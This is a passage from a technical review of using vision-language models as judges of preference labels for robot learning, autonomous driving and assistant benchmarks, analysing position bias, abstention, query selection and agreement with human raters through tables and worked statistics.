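| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 54% | 40% | 6% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
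| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 54% | 41% | 6% | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 37% | 56% | 7% | 60.4% | 0.21 |

Accuracy excludes the "no preference" answers. The kappas are approximated as 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement, which works here because every pair appears in both orders. A judge that always answered "second" would score 49.5% rather than 50% because 100 of the comparisons compare an image with itself.

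Ovis2 therefore shows position bias on all four of its tasks, not just the drawer. On the door and the drawer, its labels are no better than always giving the same answer. Müller and Kudenko suggest that these objects look unlike anything in the model's training data. The drawer is bright green, and the door is solid black with an oddly shaped handle.

Qwen3-VL did better than Ovis2 with half the parameters and busier images, but some of its advantage may come from its prompt rather than the model. The prompt told it to judge the state of the object first, and the gripper's distance only if the object's state was the same in both images, which is the same rule the oracle uses. The Meta-World prompt given to Ovis2 stated only the goal and left out the oracle's criteria.

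### What asking in both orders would achieve

One remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and keep the label only if the judge picks the same image both times. Müller and Kudenko used both orders only to measure the bias, but their counts are enough to estimate the effect of this filter.

When Ovis2 answers "second" in both orders, one answer is right and one is wrong, so only pairs for which it chose the same image twice can move its accuracy away from 50%. On the window task it gave about 5,470 right answers, 520 more than the 4,950 it would have got by always answering "second". Each pair for which it chose the right image twice adds one to this surplus, and each for which it chose the wrong image twice subtracts one. Choosing the same image twice requires answering "first" once, which Ovis2 did only 639 times, so at most 639 pairs can pass the filter. For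 the surplus to reach 520, at least 90% of the pairs that pass must be right.

| Task | Pairs that would pass | Correct labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | at most 13% | at least 90% |
| Press a button | at most 39% | at least 75% |
| Open a door | at most 23% | at most 46% |
| Open a drawer | at most 12% | at most 39% |

On the window and the button, the filter would turn nearly useless labels into good ones, though it would double the number of queries and discard most pairs. On the door and the drawer, the labels that passed would be wrong more often than right. Ovis2 was evidently responding to something in those pictures, but it wasn't progress towards the goal. A team that saw only that the surviving labels were consistent would have no way of telling the two cases apart. Checking a few dozen survivors against another source would do it. (The 100 images for each of these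 tasks come from only two runs of the robot, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other recordings.)

Müller and Kudenko also tested a training loss known to resist random label errors, but it brought no improvement. They suggest that the bias towards the second image may be the reason, because it makes the errors less random than the noise the loss can handle.

### The same labels as a hint and as a reward

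How much harm bad labels do also depends on what the robot does with them. Müller and Kudenko, as mentioned earlier, use the learned score Φ only as a hint. Each move from state *s* to state *s′* earns the bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of a true reward for completing the task, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. The robot gains when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses when it goes back, so it cannot collect points by going in circles. The bonuses cancel over an episode in such a way that the best policy stays the best, however poor the scores are.

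The researchers also added the *RL-VLM-F* reward directly to the true reward. This helped about as much as the hints did on the window and the microwave. On the button, the burner and the light switch, it hindered the learning of good policies, while the hints still helped. Label accuracy didn't predict which tasks suffered, since the burner's labels were 70% accurate and the window's only 55%. Even a kappa of 0.40 therefore did not guarantee that labels were safe to use as a direct reward. With hints, robots learned slightly faster than with the true reward alone, even on the door and the drawer, where the labels were at chance level.

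### Similar images and abstention

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the *RL-VLM-F* prompt and found two kinds of error: position bias, often in favour of the later image, and details attributed to the wrong image. For instance, a VLM that processes both images together may describe a firm grip in image A when only image B shows one. Swapping the order of the images exposes position bias but may not expose misattributed details, because the VLM can assign the same detail to the wrong image in both orders.

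Their prompt therefore has the VLM analyse each image separately before comparing them, and encourages it to abstain when the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues say that this markedly reduced both errors and allowed tasks to be learned where the original prompt had failed. They give no figure for position bias before and after, so it is hard to know how much remains.

They do give figures for abstention. They took pairs of images from successful demonstrations of four Meta-World tasks and varied the number of frames between the two images. Five open models labelled the pairs: two sizes of Qwen3-VL, two sizes of InternVL3.5, and InternVL3 with 78 billion parameters. The last column below is a rough calculation from the two columns before it.

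| Frames apart | Abstained | Correct when answered | Labels from 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 15 right, 9 wrong |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 25 right, 4 wrong |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 32 right, 1 wrong |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 51 right, fewer than 1 wrong |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 71 right, fewer than 1 wrong |

Some of the fall in abstention in the table occurs because tasks with short demonstrations have no distant pairs and drop out of the lower rows. One of these tasks, closing a door, had the most abstentions. For the two tasks present in every row, opening a drawer and pressing a button, abstention still fell from 69% to 28%.

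This test is also easy in one respect, because the later frame in a successful demonstration is nearly always the better one. A robot in training produces failed attempts, and two of these can look very different without either being closer to the goal. The near-perfect accuracy on distant pairs is therefore probably an upper limit on these models' accuracy during training.

Even so, Ovis2 did much worse than the five models. Two frames drawn at random from runs of 50 steps are about 17 steps apart on average, and at that distance the five models were right 97% of the time when they answered. Ovis2 saw mostly pairs of that kind, on similar tasks, and stayed close to chance. The difficulty of the pairs can't explain that, so the model or the prompt must account for much of the gap.

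For the five models, pairs with many abstentions also had many errors, so an abstention was a useful warning within a single judge. Abstention rates were less useful for comparing judges, because Ovis2, the worst judge of all, almost never abstained. A low rate may mean that the pairs are easy or that the judge answers even when they are hard.

### Spending queries on pairs the judge can answer

An abstention costs as much as a label and teaches the reward model nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore try to predict it. A small network compares the two images, both as a whole and patch by patch, and estimates the chance that the VLM will give an answer. It learns from the VLM's earlier answers and refusals and keeps learning as the robot's behaviour changes. The method then ranks candidate pairs by

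$$\text{score} = P(\text{answer}) \times \text{information gain}$$

Information gain measures how much a label would help decide between competing reward models. Suppose two reward models, both trained on the labels so far, predict the chance that image B is better. The uncertainty of a prediction *p* is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. The gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the two predictions. It is large when the models confidently disagree.

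| Pair (invented figures) | Predictions for B | Information gain | Chance of an answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical images | 90% and 10% | 0.53 | 20% | 0.11 |
| Drawer slightly open, drawer half open | 90% and 40% | 0.21 | 80% | 0.17 |
| Drawer shut, drawer fully open | 95% and 90% | under 0.01 | 98% | under 0.01 |

For the second pair, the average prediction is 65%, which has an uncertainty of 0.93 bits. The separate predictions have uncertainties of 0.47 and 0.97 bits, which average 0.72, so the information gain is 0.21 bits. The first pair has the highest information gain, and the third has the highest chance of an answer, though the reward models already agree on it. The second pair has the highest product of the two, so it ranks first. The method then chooses a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs so that it doesn't use 40 queries on the same moment.

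To compare selection rules with fewer resources, Wu and colleagues replaced the VLM with a simulated judge that abstained and erred about as often as the five real VLMs. On drawer-opening, the robots' success rate at the end of training was 14% when pairs were chosen at random, 21% when they were chosen by information gain alone, 70% by the chance of an answer alone and 81% by the product of the two. The last two results overlap because the runs varied, but the gap was wider halfway through training, when the chance of an answer alone gave 22% and the product gave 58%. Most of the benefit at the end came from avoiding pairs on which the judge would abstain.

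A run with a real judge supports the same conclusion. To reach 30% success on the drawer, *RL-VLM-F* needed 1,640 queries, of which 55.5% ended in abstention. *SPEAR* needed 960, of which 29.6% did. That left about 730 usable labels for *RL-VLM-F* and 676 for *SPEAR*, so *SPEAR* needed fewer queries almost entirely because a smaller share ended in abstention. The time fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1. Each query took about 30 seconds, even on eight data-centre graphics cards. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, so a large VLM is not necessarily faster than human raters.

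The rule's weakness is that it maximises the number of answers, whether or not they are correct. With the five models, more answers also meant more correct answers. But with a judge like Ovis2, which labelled every pair on the button and the window, the predictor would learn that every pair is answerable. The rule would then select pairs by information gain alone, and could concentrate the budget on the close calls that the judge handles worst. A team should check that its judge abstains on hard pairs before relying on this method. The refused pairs can still be used, since ROVED, a method covered later, sends doubtful pairs to a more expensive source.

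Across six Meta-World tasks, *SPEAR* averaged 88.2% success midway through training and 88.9% at the end, which is the figure in its abstract. *RL-VLM-F* ended at 65.1%. The abstract reports a lead of 23.3 points, but the results show 22.9 midway and 23.8 at the end. Robots trained on the simulator's own labels ended at 51.4%, with 5% on the window task and 10% on the drawer task.

Neither comparison changes only the source of the labels, so the results don't show that VLM labels are better than the simulator's. *SPEAR* also starts the robot with a rough reward program written by the VLM and extra random exploration. In an ablation, removing both cut success from 88% to 25%. *RL-VLM-F* has neither, but it draws its pairs at random, whereas the robots with simulator labels used a rule that favours uncertain pairs.

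### Hesitation, grip and whole videos

So far the judge has seen one image from each attempt. A still image can show how far a door has opened, but not whether the robot approached it smoothly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues give the VLM 10 to 20 key frames per attempt, taken from pauses, abrupt movements and changes of phase. They also give a language model the recorded positions and movements as text. GPT-4o played both parts, and its failures on a door-opening task were revealing:

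- In one pair, both attempts failed and ended in similar positions. The VLM could not choose. From the coordinates, the language model correctly preferred the attempt that had moved steadily towards the handle.
- In another, both attempts opened the door, but one hesitated and drifted back on the way. Only the language model noticed.
- In a third, the gripper took hold of the door on the hinge side. The VLM saw the mistake, and the language model rated the attempts as equal.
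- In the last, only one attempt opened the door. The language model judged both successful, misled by similar coordinates.

The method queries each model several times with the order of the videos shuffled and takes the majority label. Its confidence in that label is normally the average of the confidence reported with the majority answers and the majority's share of the vote. If four of five answers favour A with a reported confidence of 0.9, the confidence in A is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

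Random shuffling does not reliably protect against a judge that favors one position. Suppose a judge always answers "second" and is asked five times. The same video will be second at least four times in 12 of the 32 possible sequences, or 37.5%, and the vote would then show strong agreement that reflects only the order of the videos. With an even number of queries, half in each order, such a judge would always produce a tie, and the method could treat the pair as undecided.

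If the two models agree and at least one is confident, the method keeps their label. If they disagree, it favours a confident VLM when the key frames look very different, and a confident language model when one attempt moves much more jerkily than the other. If neither model is confident, the pair gets no label. The method weighs all of these conditions by degree, without fixed cut-offs.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that the combination gave more correct labels and fewer undecided ones than *RL-VLM-F*, though they again show this only in charts, without stating the numbers. Removing either the repeated votes or the combination of the two models made the labels less accurate and the robots less successful, and removing the combination did more harm. Giving one model both the images and the numbers worked poorly. Better judging doesn't explain all of the drop in undecided pairs, because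 the method also starts training with varied attempts written by a language model, which are easier to tell apart than random movements.

Human experts also labeled 200 pairs of button-pressing attempts. The VLM tended to agree with the experts more often as the visual difference between the attempts grew. *RL-VLM-F* and *SPEAR* found the same pattern against a simulator's reward, so it isn't limited to written rewards.

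Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, train a judge on whole videos instead of prompting a ready-made one. They start from a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters and use about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Three rules label the comparisons automatically: a successful attempt ranks above a failed one, a video of the requested task ranks above a video of another task, and a video playing forward ranks above one that goes into reverse partway through. Each frame of a reversed video may look normal, so the model has to learn from the order of the frames. Every video supplies eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue.

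In one example, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's estimate of progress rises during the approach and falls sharply at the drop. The estimate from RoboReward, a rival model trained only to score progress, stays high.

Liang and colleagues score each model's ranking of attempts by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On new recordings from three institutions, Robometer scored 0.64. GPT-5 mini, prompted to estimate progress from shuffled frames, scored 0.19. If no scores were tied, Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and GPT-5 mini about 60%. A version of Robometer trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and then adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

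All of these versions saw videos, so the gains reflect the value of training on comparisons and failures and don't tell us whether videos work better than final frames. Every model in this test scored each attempt alone, so GPT-5 mini's 0.19 doesn't measure how well it would label a pair if it saw both attempts together.

### Larger and newer judges

Larger models have not reliably produced better labels on these tasks. The Qwen3-VL model outperformed Ovis2, which was twice its size but had a less helpful prompt. RoboReward scored 0.50 on the ranking test with 4 billion parameters and 0.47 with 8 billion. Wu and colleagues also trained a real two-armed robot with labels from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The robot learned to open a drawer after 720 comparisons, open a window after 660 and push a ball after 500. It had the same head start as in simulation, and a person reset the objects.

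There is little evidence on stronger models. None of these studies used the largest commercial models of 2026 as a judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 mini is a small version of GPT-5. Position bias may not disappear with scale, since Ogata and colleagues found it in a commercial Gemini model, although they were comparing edited videos and not robots.

Better vision should help with some of the failures, such as the black door with the strange handle or a grip credited to the wrong image. It will help less when the image doesn't contain the answer. Müller and Kudenko note that a flat image from a fixed camera may lose the information needed to match the oracle, and Liang and colleagues note that contact forces and a weakening grip can't be seen until something slips. For such pairs, a simulator's coordinates or a force sensor on the robot would be a better source of labels than any VLM.

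## Driving: vision-language model labels against human labels

A simulator's coordinates can show whether a drawer has been opened, but not whether a driver overtook fairly or gave a cyclist enough room, so researchers check a VLM's driving labels against human labels. In a racing game, a VLM agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, provided it had the game's measurements as well as the video. On recordings of real roads, adding VLM labels to a model's training gave better results than adding human labels on one measure and worse on another.

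### Racing with video and measurements

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains racing agents from a written goal to win, obey the rules of motorsport and be a good sport. A language model writes several reward functions, and the system trains an agent with each one. A VLM then compares the agents in pairs, and the system picks the best by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the VLM's labels. The language model revises that agent's reward function using a person's written comments, and the cycle repeats.

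For each label, GPT-4.1 receives up to three minutes of each agent's race, cut into 15-second clips, along with the game's data for every frame. It describes the two agents' clips side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and chooses an agent, with no option to declare a tie.

To check these labels, the researchers picked ten training rounds at random. Each round had five agents and so ten possible pairs. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 of these 100 pairs from video, without knowing which agent was which, and every pair received labels from at least two people.

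| Source compared with a human expert | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Another human expert | 78.54% | 0.57 |
| VLM with video and game data | 74.14% | 0.48 |
| VLM with game data only | 71.48% | 0.43 |
| VLM with video only | 62.96% | 0.26 |

The kappas are calculated as 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate, assuming balanced labels and no ties. With 100 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about four points, so the gap between the VLM and a second expert could be chance. The VLM's 11-point drop without the game data is less likely to be chance. However, each agent appears in four pairs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 100 independent pairs would give.

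The human raters had only the video, so it must contain most of what a judge needs, but GPT-4.1 evidently failed to extract it. Some of the missing information is easy to measure but hard to see. For example, the game counts a car as off the track when any of its four tyres leaves the racing area, which may take up only a few pixels in a frame. If a team's simulator or vehicle records such facts, the team should give them to the model judge. Newer models may read video better than GPT-4.1 did, and would then benefit less from this data.

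Adding pictures to the numerical data improved the result by less than three points, which could be noise. The pictures may still be worth including as a check on the numbers, because numbers can also mislead a judge, as they did in one of *PRIMT*'s door-opening pairs.

Ma and colleagues treat the 78.54% agreement between people as an upper bound for the VLM. It isn't quite one, because a judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each expert gives the majority's answer with probability *q*, independently and on every pair alike. Two experts agree if both give that answer or both miss it:

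$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.785 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.88$$

The real ceiling would then be about 88%. On the same assumptions, the VLM gave the majority's answer on 82% of pairs with both inputs and 67% with video alone. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but they suggest that the VLM was further behind a single expert than the raw agreement implies.

The labels also didn't replace people's written comments. In one set of runs, the VLM chose the best agent in each round and a language model wrote the comments. Only three of the ten final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and time off the track, compared with all ten when a person wrote the comments. Ma and colleagues did not run a version in which people chose the agents, so their study measures agreement between VLM and human labels, but not how human labels would have changed the result.

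### A written driving score and VLMs against one expert

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a written score and several VLMs with a human expert on the same 1,166 pairs of planned routes. The score, called EPDMS, combines rules about collisions, traffic lights, progress, comfort and lane keeping. Its lane-keeping part drops to zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even to pass a stopped vehicle.

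| Source compared with the expert | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 48.0% | −0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 0.10 |
| The same Qwen model after training on this task | 76.0% | 0.52 |

Song and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which EPDMS tends to fail, so its 41.4% accuracy on them does not measure its accuracy on ordinary driving. The main author labelled every pair and discarded the ambiguous ones. Nobody measured how often a second expert would agree with these labels.

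The trained model's 76% is also less impressive than it looks. Every pair compares the route a human driver took with an alternative from a fixed library, and the expert preferred the human driver's route in 912 pairs, or 78%. A model that had only learned to recognise human driving could therefore score above 76%. The training labels may have encouraged the model to learn this, since the researchers marked the human route as better for pairs that traded lane keeping against progress.

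GPT-5's low agreement may partly reflect its instructions. When the researchers gave it instructions distilled from the expert's guideline, it matched the expert on 82% of the pairs that differed only in progress. Those are 503 of the 1,166 pairs, and the expert had refined the guideline while labelling them, so the figure is probably optimistic. Still, a VLM is unlikely to match an expert's trade-offs without being told what they are, and rewriting the prompt takes much less work than training a new judge.

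### How VL-DPO turns one choice into eleven pairs

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) from Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University trained a driving model with labels from a vision-language model. They started with a model that predicts where a car will go over the next five seconds. For each scene, the model produces 12 candidate trajectories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the best.

The VLM sees the view from three front cameras, now and at one-second intervals over the previous four seconds. It also gets the car's speed, its route instruction and 12 top-down pictures, each with one candidate drawn on it. The prompt then takes it through seven steps:

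1. Describe the road, the weather and the time of day.
2. Find the critical objects and say where they are.
3. Work out how those objects relate to one another and to the conditions.
4. Predict what each moving object will do.
5. Identify risks to the car.
6. Recommend an action from a fixed list, such as a lane change or a stop.
7. Pick the best of the 12 trajectories.

Pairing the pick with each of the other candidates gives 11 preference pairs. The model then trains on them with DPO, which lowers this loss for a preferred trajectory *w* and a rejected one *l*:

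$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *w* and halves that of *l*, then with β = 0.5 (an invented value) the loss falls to 0.41. The method averages the loss over the 11 pairs, so having more pairs does not give a scene more weight.

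All 11 labels depend on a single choice by the VLM, which never compares the rejected trajectories with one another. Three of the labels are wrong if it picks the fourth-best trajectory, and all 11 are wrong if it picks the worst.

### What the two measures reward

The researchers scored the trained models against human ratings from a public Waymo dataset, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*. For each scene, trained raters chose three different trajectories, at least one of them good, and scored each from 0 to 10. They started at 10 and deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They could play the recording forward to see what other road users did next. Gemini could not, so it could do worse than the raters on a scene even when it had judged the available evidence well.

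The rater feedback score (RFS) gives a predicted trajectory the rating of a nearby human-rated one and reduces it with distance:

$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

Here *s* is the rating, and *d* is the error divided by the allowed error, either sideways or lengthways, whichever gives the larger result. At higher speeds, the allowed error after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. Suppose a prediction is within the limits of a trajectory rated 10 after three seconds, but 2.7 metres to the side of it after five. It scores 10 at three seconds and 3.2 at five, for an average of 6.6, provided no other rated trajectory would give it a higher score. The lowest possible final score is 4.

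Average displacement error, a simpler measure, is the average distance in metres between the predicted trajectory and the one that people rated highest, so lower is better. A prediction that follows an equally good alternative route scores worse on this measure but may not score worse on RFS.

### Did the VLM's labels train the better model?

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues compared five versions of the model:

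| Training | RFS | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| VLM pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated human trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then VLM pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The model trained on VLM-labelled pairs scored 0.15 higher on RFS, while the model trained on human-labelled pairs had a displacement error 21 centimetres lower. The paper gives one figure for each model and no spread between runs, so either difference might change if the researchers trained the models again.

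The model with the highest RFS also learned from human ratings. Imitating the trajectory people rated highest raised RFS by 0.55, and training on the VLM pairs then added 0.32. Without imitation, training on the VLM pairs raised RFS by only 0.15 and moved the car further from the path people preferred. This result supports using VLM labels in addition to human labels, but not in place of them.

The researchers suggest that the VLM pairs worked better because they were more systematic and more numerous, with up to 11 per scene against three from the human ratings. They also say the human ratings can be noisy. But choosing one item from 12 gives at most log₂ 12 = 3.6 bits of information, and fully ranking three items gives at most log₂ 6 = 2.6. So the VLM supplied nearly four times as many pairs per scene but, by this measure, only about 1.4 times as much information.

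Another version of the model suggests that many pairs may not be necessary. It used no pairs at all, only the VLM's recommended action from step 6, which it received as an extra input. After imitation, it reached an RFS of 8.06 and an error of 2.72 metres. (It needs the VLM's answer for every new scene, which makes it less practical in a moving car and gives it help at test time that the DPO models don't have.)

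The human and VLM pairs differ in two other ways. The human pairs reuse the top-rated trajectory that the model has already imitated, so they partly repeat what it has learned, whereas the VLM's pick may be new. The VLM pairs consist of the model's own predictions, including mistakes it is likely to make, whereas the human-rated trajectories came from a separate generator, and the raters chose them to differ from one another. Either difference could help the VLM pairs even if the VLM were a worse judge than the raters.

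There is little direct evidence of how well the VLM judged trajectories. The original model's 12 trajectories had an average RFS of 7.08, the expected score of a random pick. The model's own most likely trajectory scored 7.23 and the VLM's pick 7.30. The researchers attribute the small gain to RFS, which ignores improvements within the allowed error, and note that the VLM's picks reduced displacement error by 8%. Their explanation is reasonable, but the paper doesn't report the average score of the best trajectory among the 12. The VLM did well if that score was 7.4, but missed most of the available improvement if it was 9.

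### An experiment to separate quality from quantity

A fair test would change one factor at a time. Each row below describes two training runs that differ only in the factor named on the right.

| Run | Compared with | Factor tested |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM picks one of the model's 12 trajectories, giving 11 pairs | A person picks one of the same 12, giving 11 pairs | Label quality |
| The VLM's 11 pairs | Three of those pairs, drawn at random | Number of pairs |
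| The VLM ranks the three trajectories that people rated | People's ranking of the same three | Label quality on trajectories that raters chose |
| The VLM's pick from the 12 | A random pick from the 12 | Whether the choice matters at all |

If 11 human-labeled pairs beat 11 VLM-labeled pairs, the VLM's higher RFS in the published comparison probably came from the number of pairs or the choice of trajectories. If the VLM labels still did better with equal numbers of pairs on the same trajectories, that would be good evidence that they are better labels. One set of runs should include the imitation step and a second set should leave it out, because imitation may hide differences between the labels. Each run should also be repeated several times, since the published gap is only 0.15.

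The test on the three rated trajectories needs no new human labels. The public dataset has ratings for 479 validation scenes, which gives up to 1,437 pairs before removing ties. Having a VLM label each pair in both orders would give a kappa between the VLM and the raters, which the VL-DPO paper doesn't report. That kappa would probably overstate how well the VLM agrees with people on the 12 candidates, because the raters were told to include weaker alternatives and the candidates may be much more alike.

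Training on these ratings is harder for an outside team. The 2,037 public training scenes have no ratings, and Xu, Jerfel and colleagues don't say where they got the ratings they used for training. Anyone without access to Waymo's unreleased data would have to split the 479 rated scenes between training and testing, or pay for new labels.

### Robot videos and drawn paths

VLM judges have done better on robot videos. For *R2S-Eval*, three people labelled 200 pairs of videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 200 pairs from a simulator calibrated to a real robot. On average, eight open VLMs matched the majority label on 82.9% of the LIBERO pairs and 90.9% of the calibrated ones. (The paper prints 91.9% for the second figure, but its results for the eight models average 90.9%.) The same shortcut gives kappas of about 0.66 and 0.82.

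These figures are not directly comparable with those for Gran Turismo, because the majority label of three people is more consistent than one person's label. All three people agreed on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the calibrated ones. On the rest they split two to one, so one of the three possible pairings of people agreed. On average, two people therefore agreed on 0.785 + 0.215/3 = 86% of the LIBERO pairs and 87% of the calibrated ones, compared with 79% in the Gran Turismo study.

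A fourth person would match the majority a little more often than that, on about 91% of the pairs in either set if all pairs were equally hard. By this estimate, the VLMs did about as well as another person on the calibrated videos and about eight percentage points worse on LIBERO.

The mix of pairs also raises agreement. In each set, 67 of the 200 pairs compare a success with a failure, which should be easy to judge. If the VLMs got all of those right, they matched the majority on only 74% of the other LIBERO pairs, about the same as GPT-4.1 with video and data in the racing game. On the calibrated videos, the figure would be 86%. A team should therefore report agreement separately for pairs with the same outcome, because a simple success check cannot label them.

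*Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (Wu, Zhang and Brandão, 2026) reports a lower figure, though on a different scale. VLMs had to choose the path that matched an instruction, such as staying away from a lamp. On navigation problems, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, was right 71.4% of the time. It scored 74.4% on distance from objects and 63.9% on path style, such as straight or zigzag.

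The VLM could have more than two paths to choose from, so the formula 2p − 1 for kappa does not apply. With two equally likely answers, 71.4% would give a kappa of 0.43, but with four it would give 0.62. The researchers also wrote each instruction to fit one path, so their answer key records which path matches the instruction rather than which path people would prefer.

The study is more useful as a guide to presenting trajectories. The VLMs did best when all the paths were drawn as coloured dots in one image. Scoring each path in a separate image worked less well, probably because the scores were inconsistent between queries. A gallery of small screenshots did only slightly better than guessing, which the researchers attribute to the lack of detail in each picture. VL-DPO's composite of 12 small maps might have the same problem, which a team could check by testing the VLM with fewer, larger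 maps.

The VLMs often failed to identify the shortest or longest path. A few lines of code can measure every path exactly, so a written oracle should label pairs that depend on path length.

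## Three 2026 audits against people: RideWay, WorldOracle and LH-Bench

Code can measure a path exactly or count the steps an assistant took to finish a job, but such measurements make good preference labels only if people judge by the same quantity. Three benchmarks published in 2026 checked automatic scores against people's choices. One uses a formula that counts steps, another compares videos with a real recording, and the third has a VLM grade videos. They report agreement differently, which affects how good each source of labels looks.

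### A formula for wasted effort

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI assistants that book rides in a simulated Chinese-language service. Two assistants can both book a valid trip even though one asks for the same address three times, so the paper defines a score called Efficiency Utility to tell them apart. This score is a written oracle that labels pairs in the same way as one for videos, but it applies to text transcripts.

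Human annotators first did each task themselves, with the same simulated customer. The median numbers of tool calls (searches, bookings and other commands to the service) and of messages to the customer became the reference for that task. The score penalises only the excess above that reference:

$$U = s \times 0.884^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \times 0.783^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}$$

Here *s* is 1 if a panel of three language models accepts the result and 0 otherwise, *e*_tool is the number of excess tool calls, and *e*_turn is the number of excess messages. Each excess tool call removes about 12% of the remaining score, and each excess message removes about 22%.

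In one airport pickup, the customer twice told the assistant to handle things itself, but it kept asking about the address. It made one excess call and sent seven excess messages, so it scored 0.884 × 0.783⁷ = 0.16. On a trip to a McDonald's, another assistant searched for five wrong guesses before using the destination it had been given. With 18 excess calls and no excess messages, it scored 0.11.

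The researchers estimated the penalties by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to 320 human preferences between successful transcripts of the same task. Under this model, a transcript with one fewer excess message has a 56% chance of being preferred, and one with one fewer excess call has a 53% chance. The utility's labels don't reflect this uncertainty, because it always picks the transcript with the higher score, whether the difference is one call or eighteen.

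Han and colleagues then tested the utility on 80 pairs from new tasks. People had a preference in 75 of them, and the utility matched it in 59 of those 75 (78.7%).

| How the transcripts differ | Pairs | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| By more than 3 excess messages | 41 | 41 |
| By 1–3 excess messages | 12 | 7 |
| Only in tool calls | 22 | 11 |

On the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, people preferred the transcript with fewer calls in 11 and the one with more calls in the other 11. A count doesn't show what the calls were for. An assistant that checks travel times to several pickup points may be protecting the customer's plans, while one that searches for guessed restaurants is wasting time. Annotators could see the difference because they read the full transcripts. A penalty on tool calls gives the same 22 labels whatever its size, and a bonus would reverse them all and still match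 people on only 11.

### What 23 pairs can establish

People may also disagree about such pairs, so a second annotator labelled 23 of them without seeing the first annotator's answers. Ties were allowed.

| Sources compared | Same label | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 18 of 23 (78.3%) | 0.658 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Utility and first annotator | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 0.179 | −0.17 to 0.53 |
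| Utility and second annotator | 14 of 23 (60.9%) | 0.377 | 0.06 to 0.69 |

The intervals come from a simple formula for kappa's standard error:

$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the raw agreement p_o over *n* independent pairs, and dividing by 1 − p_e puts it on kappa's scale. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement, p_e = (p_o − κ)/(1 − κ), from the published figures. For the two annotators, this is (0.783 − 0.658)/(1 − 0.658) = 0.365. The standard error of kappa is then 0.086/0.635 = 0.135, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.265, on each side of 0.658.

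A chance agreement so far below one half means that ties were common, perhaps about a fifth of each annotator's labels.

The sample is large enough to show that the two people agreed more often than they would by chance, but not to show whether the utility's agreement with the first annotator is moderate or nonexistent. It also leaves some doubt about whether the utility agrees less with a person than another person does. Comparing the intervals is a poor test of that, because all three sources labelled the same pairs. A better test uses only the pairs on which the first annotator agreed with exactly one of the other two sources.

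The totals of 18, 12 and 14 imply that when the first annotator matched only one of the other two, the split favored the second annotator over the utility by either six pairs to none or seven to one. Splits at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% or 7% of the time, respectively. The same comparison for the second annotator gives a split of six to two or seven to three in favor of the first annotator, which chance would easily produce. The evidence that the utility is worse than a second person is therefore suggestive but not strong.

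If the two answers are equally common and raw agreement is 75%, estimating kappa to within about 0.17 takes 100 pairs, and to within 0.10 takes about 290.

The formula also fails when agreement is perfect. On 17 other pairs, most or all of which differed in messages, the two annotators gave the same label every time, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. But two people who agree on 84% of such pairs would still match on all 17 about one time in twenty. The bootstrap, which Han and colleagues use for their own intervals, has the same problem. It draws repeated random samples from the data, and every sample would show perfect agreement.

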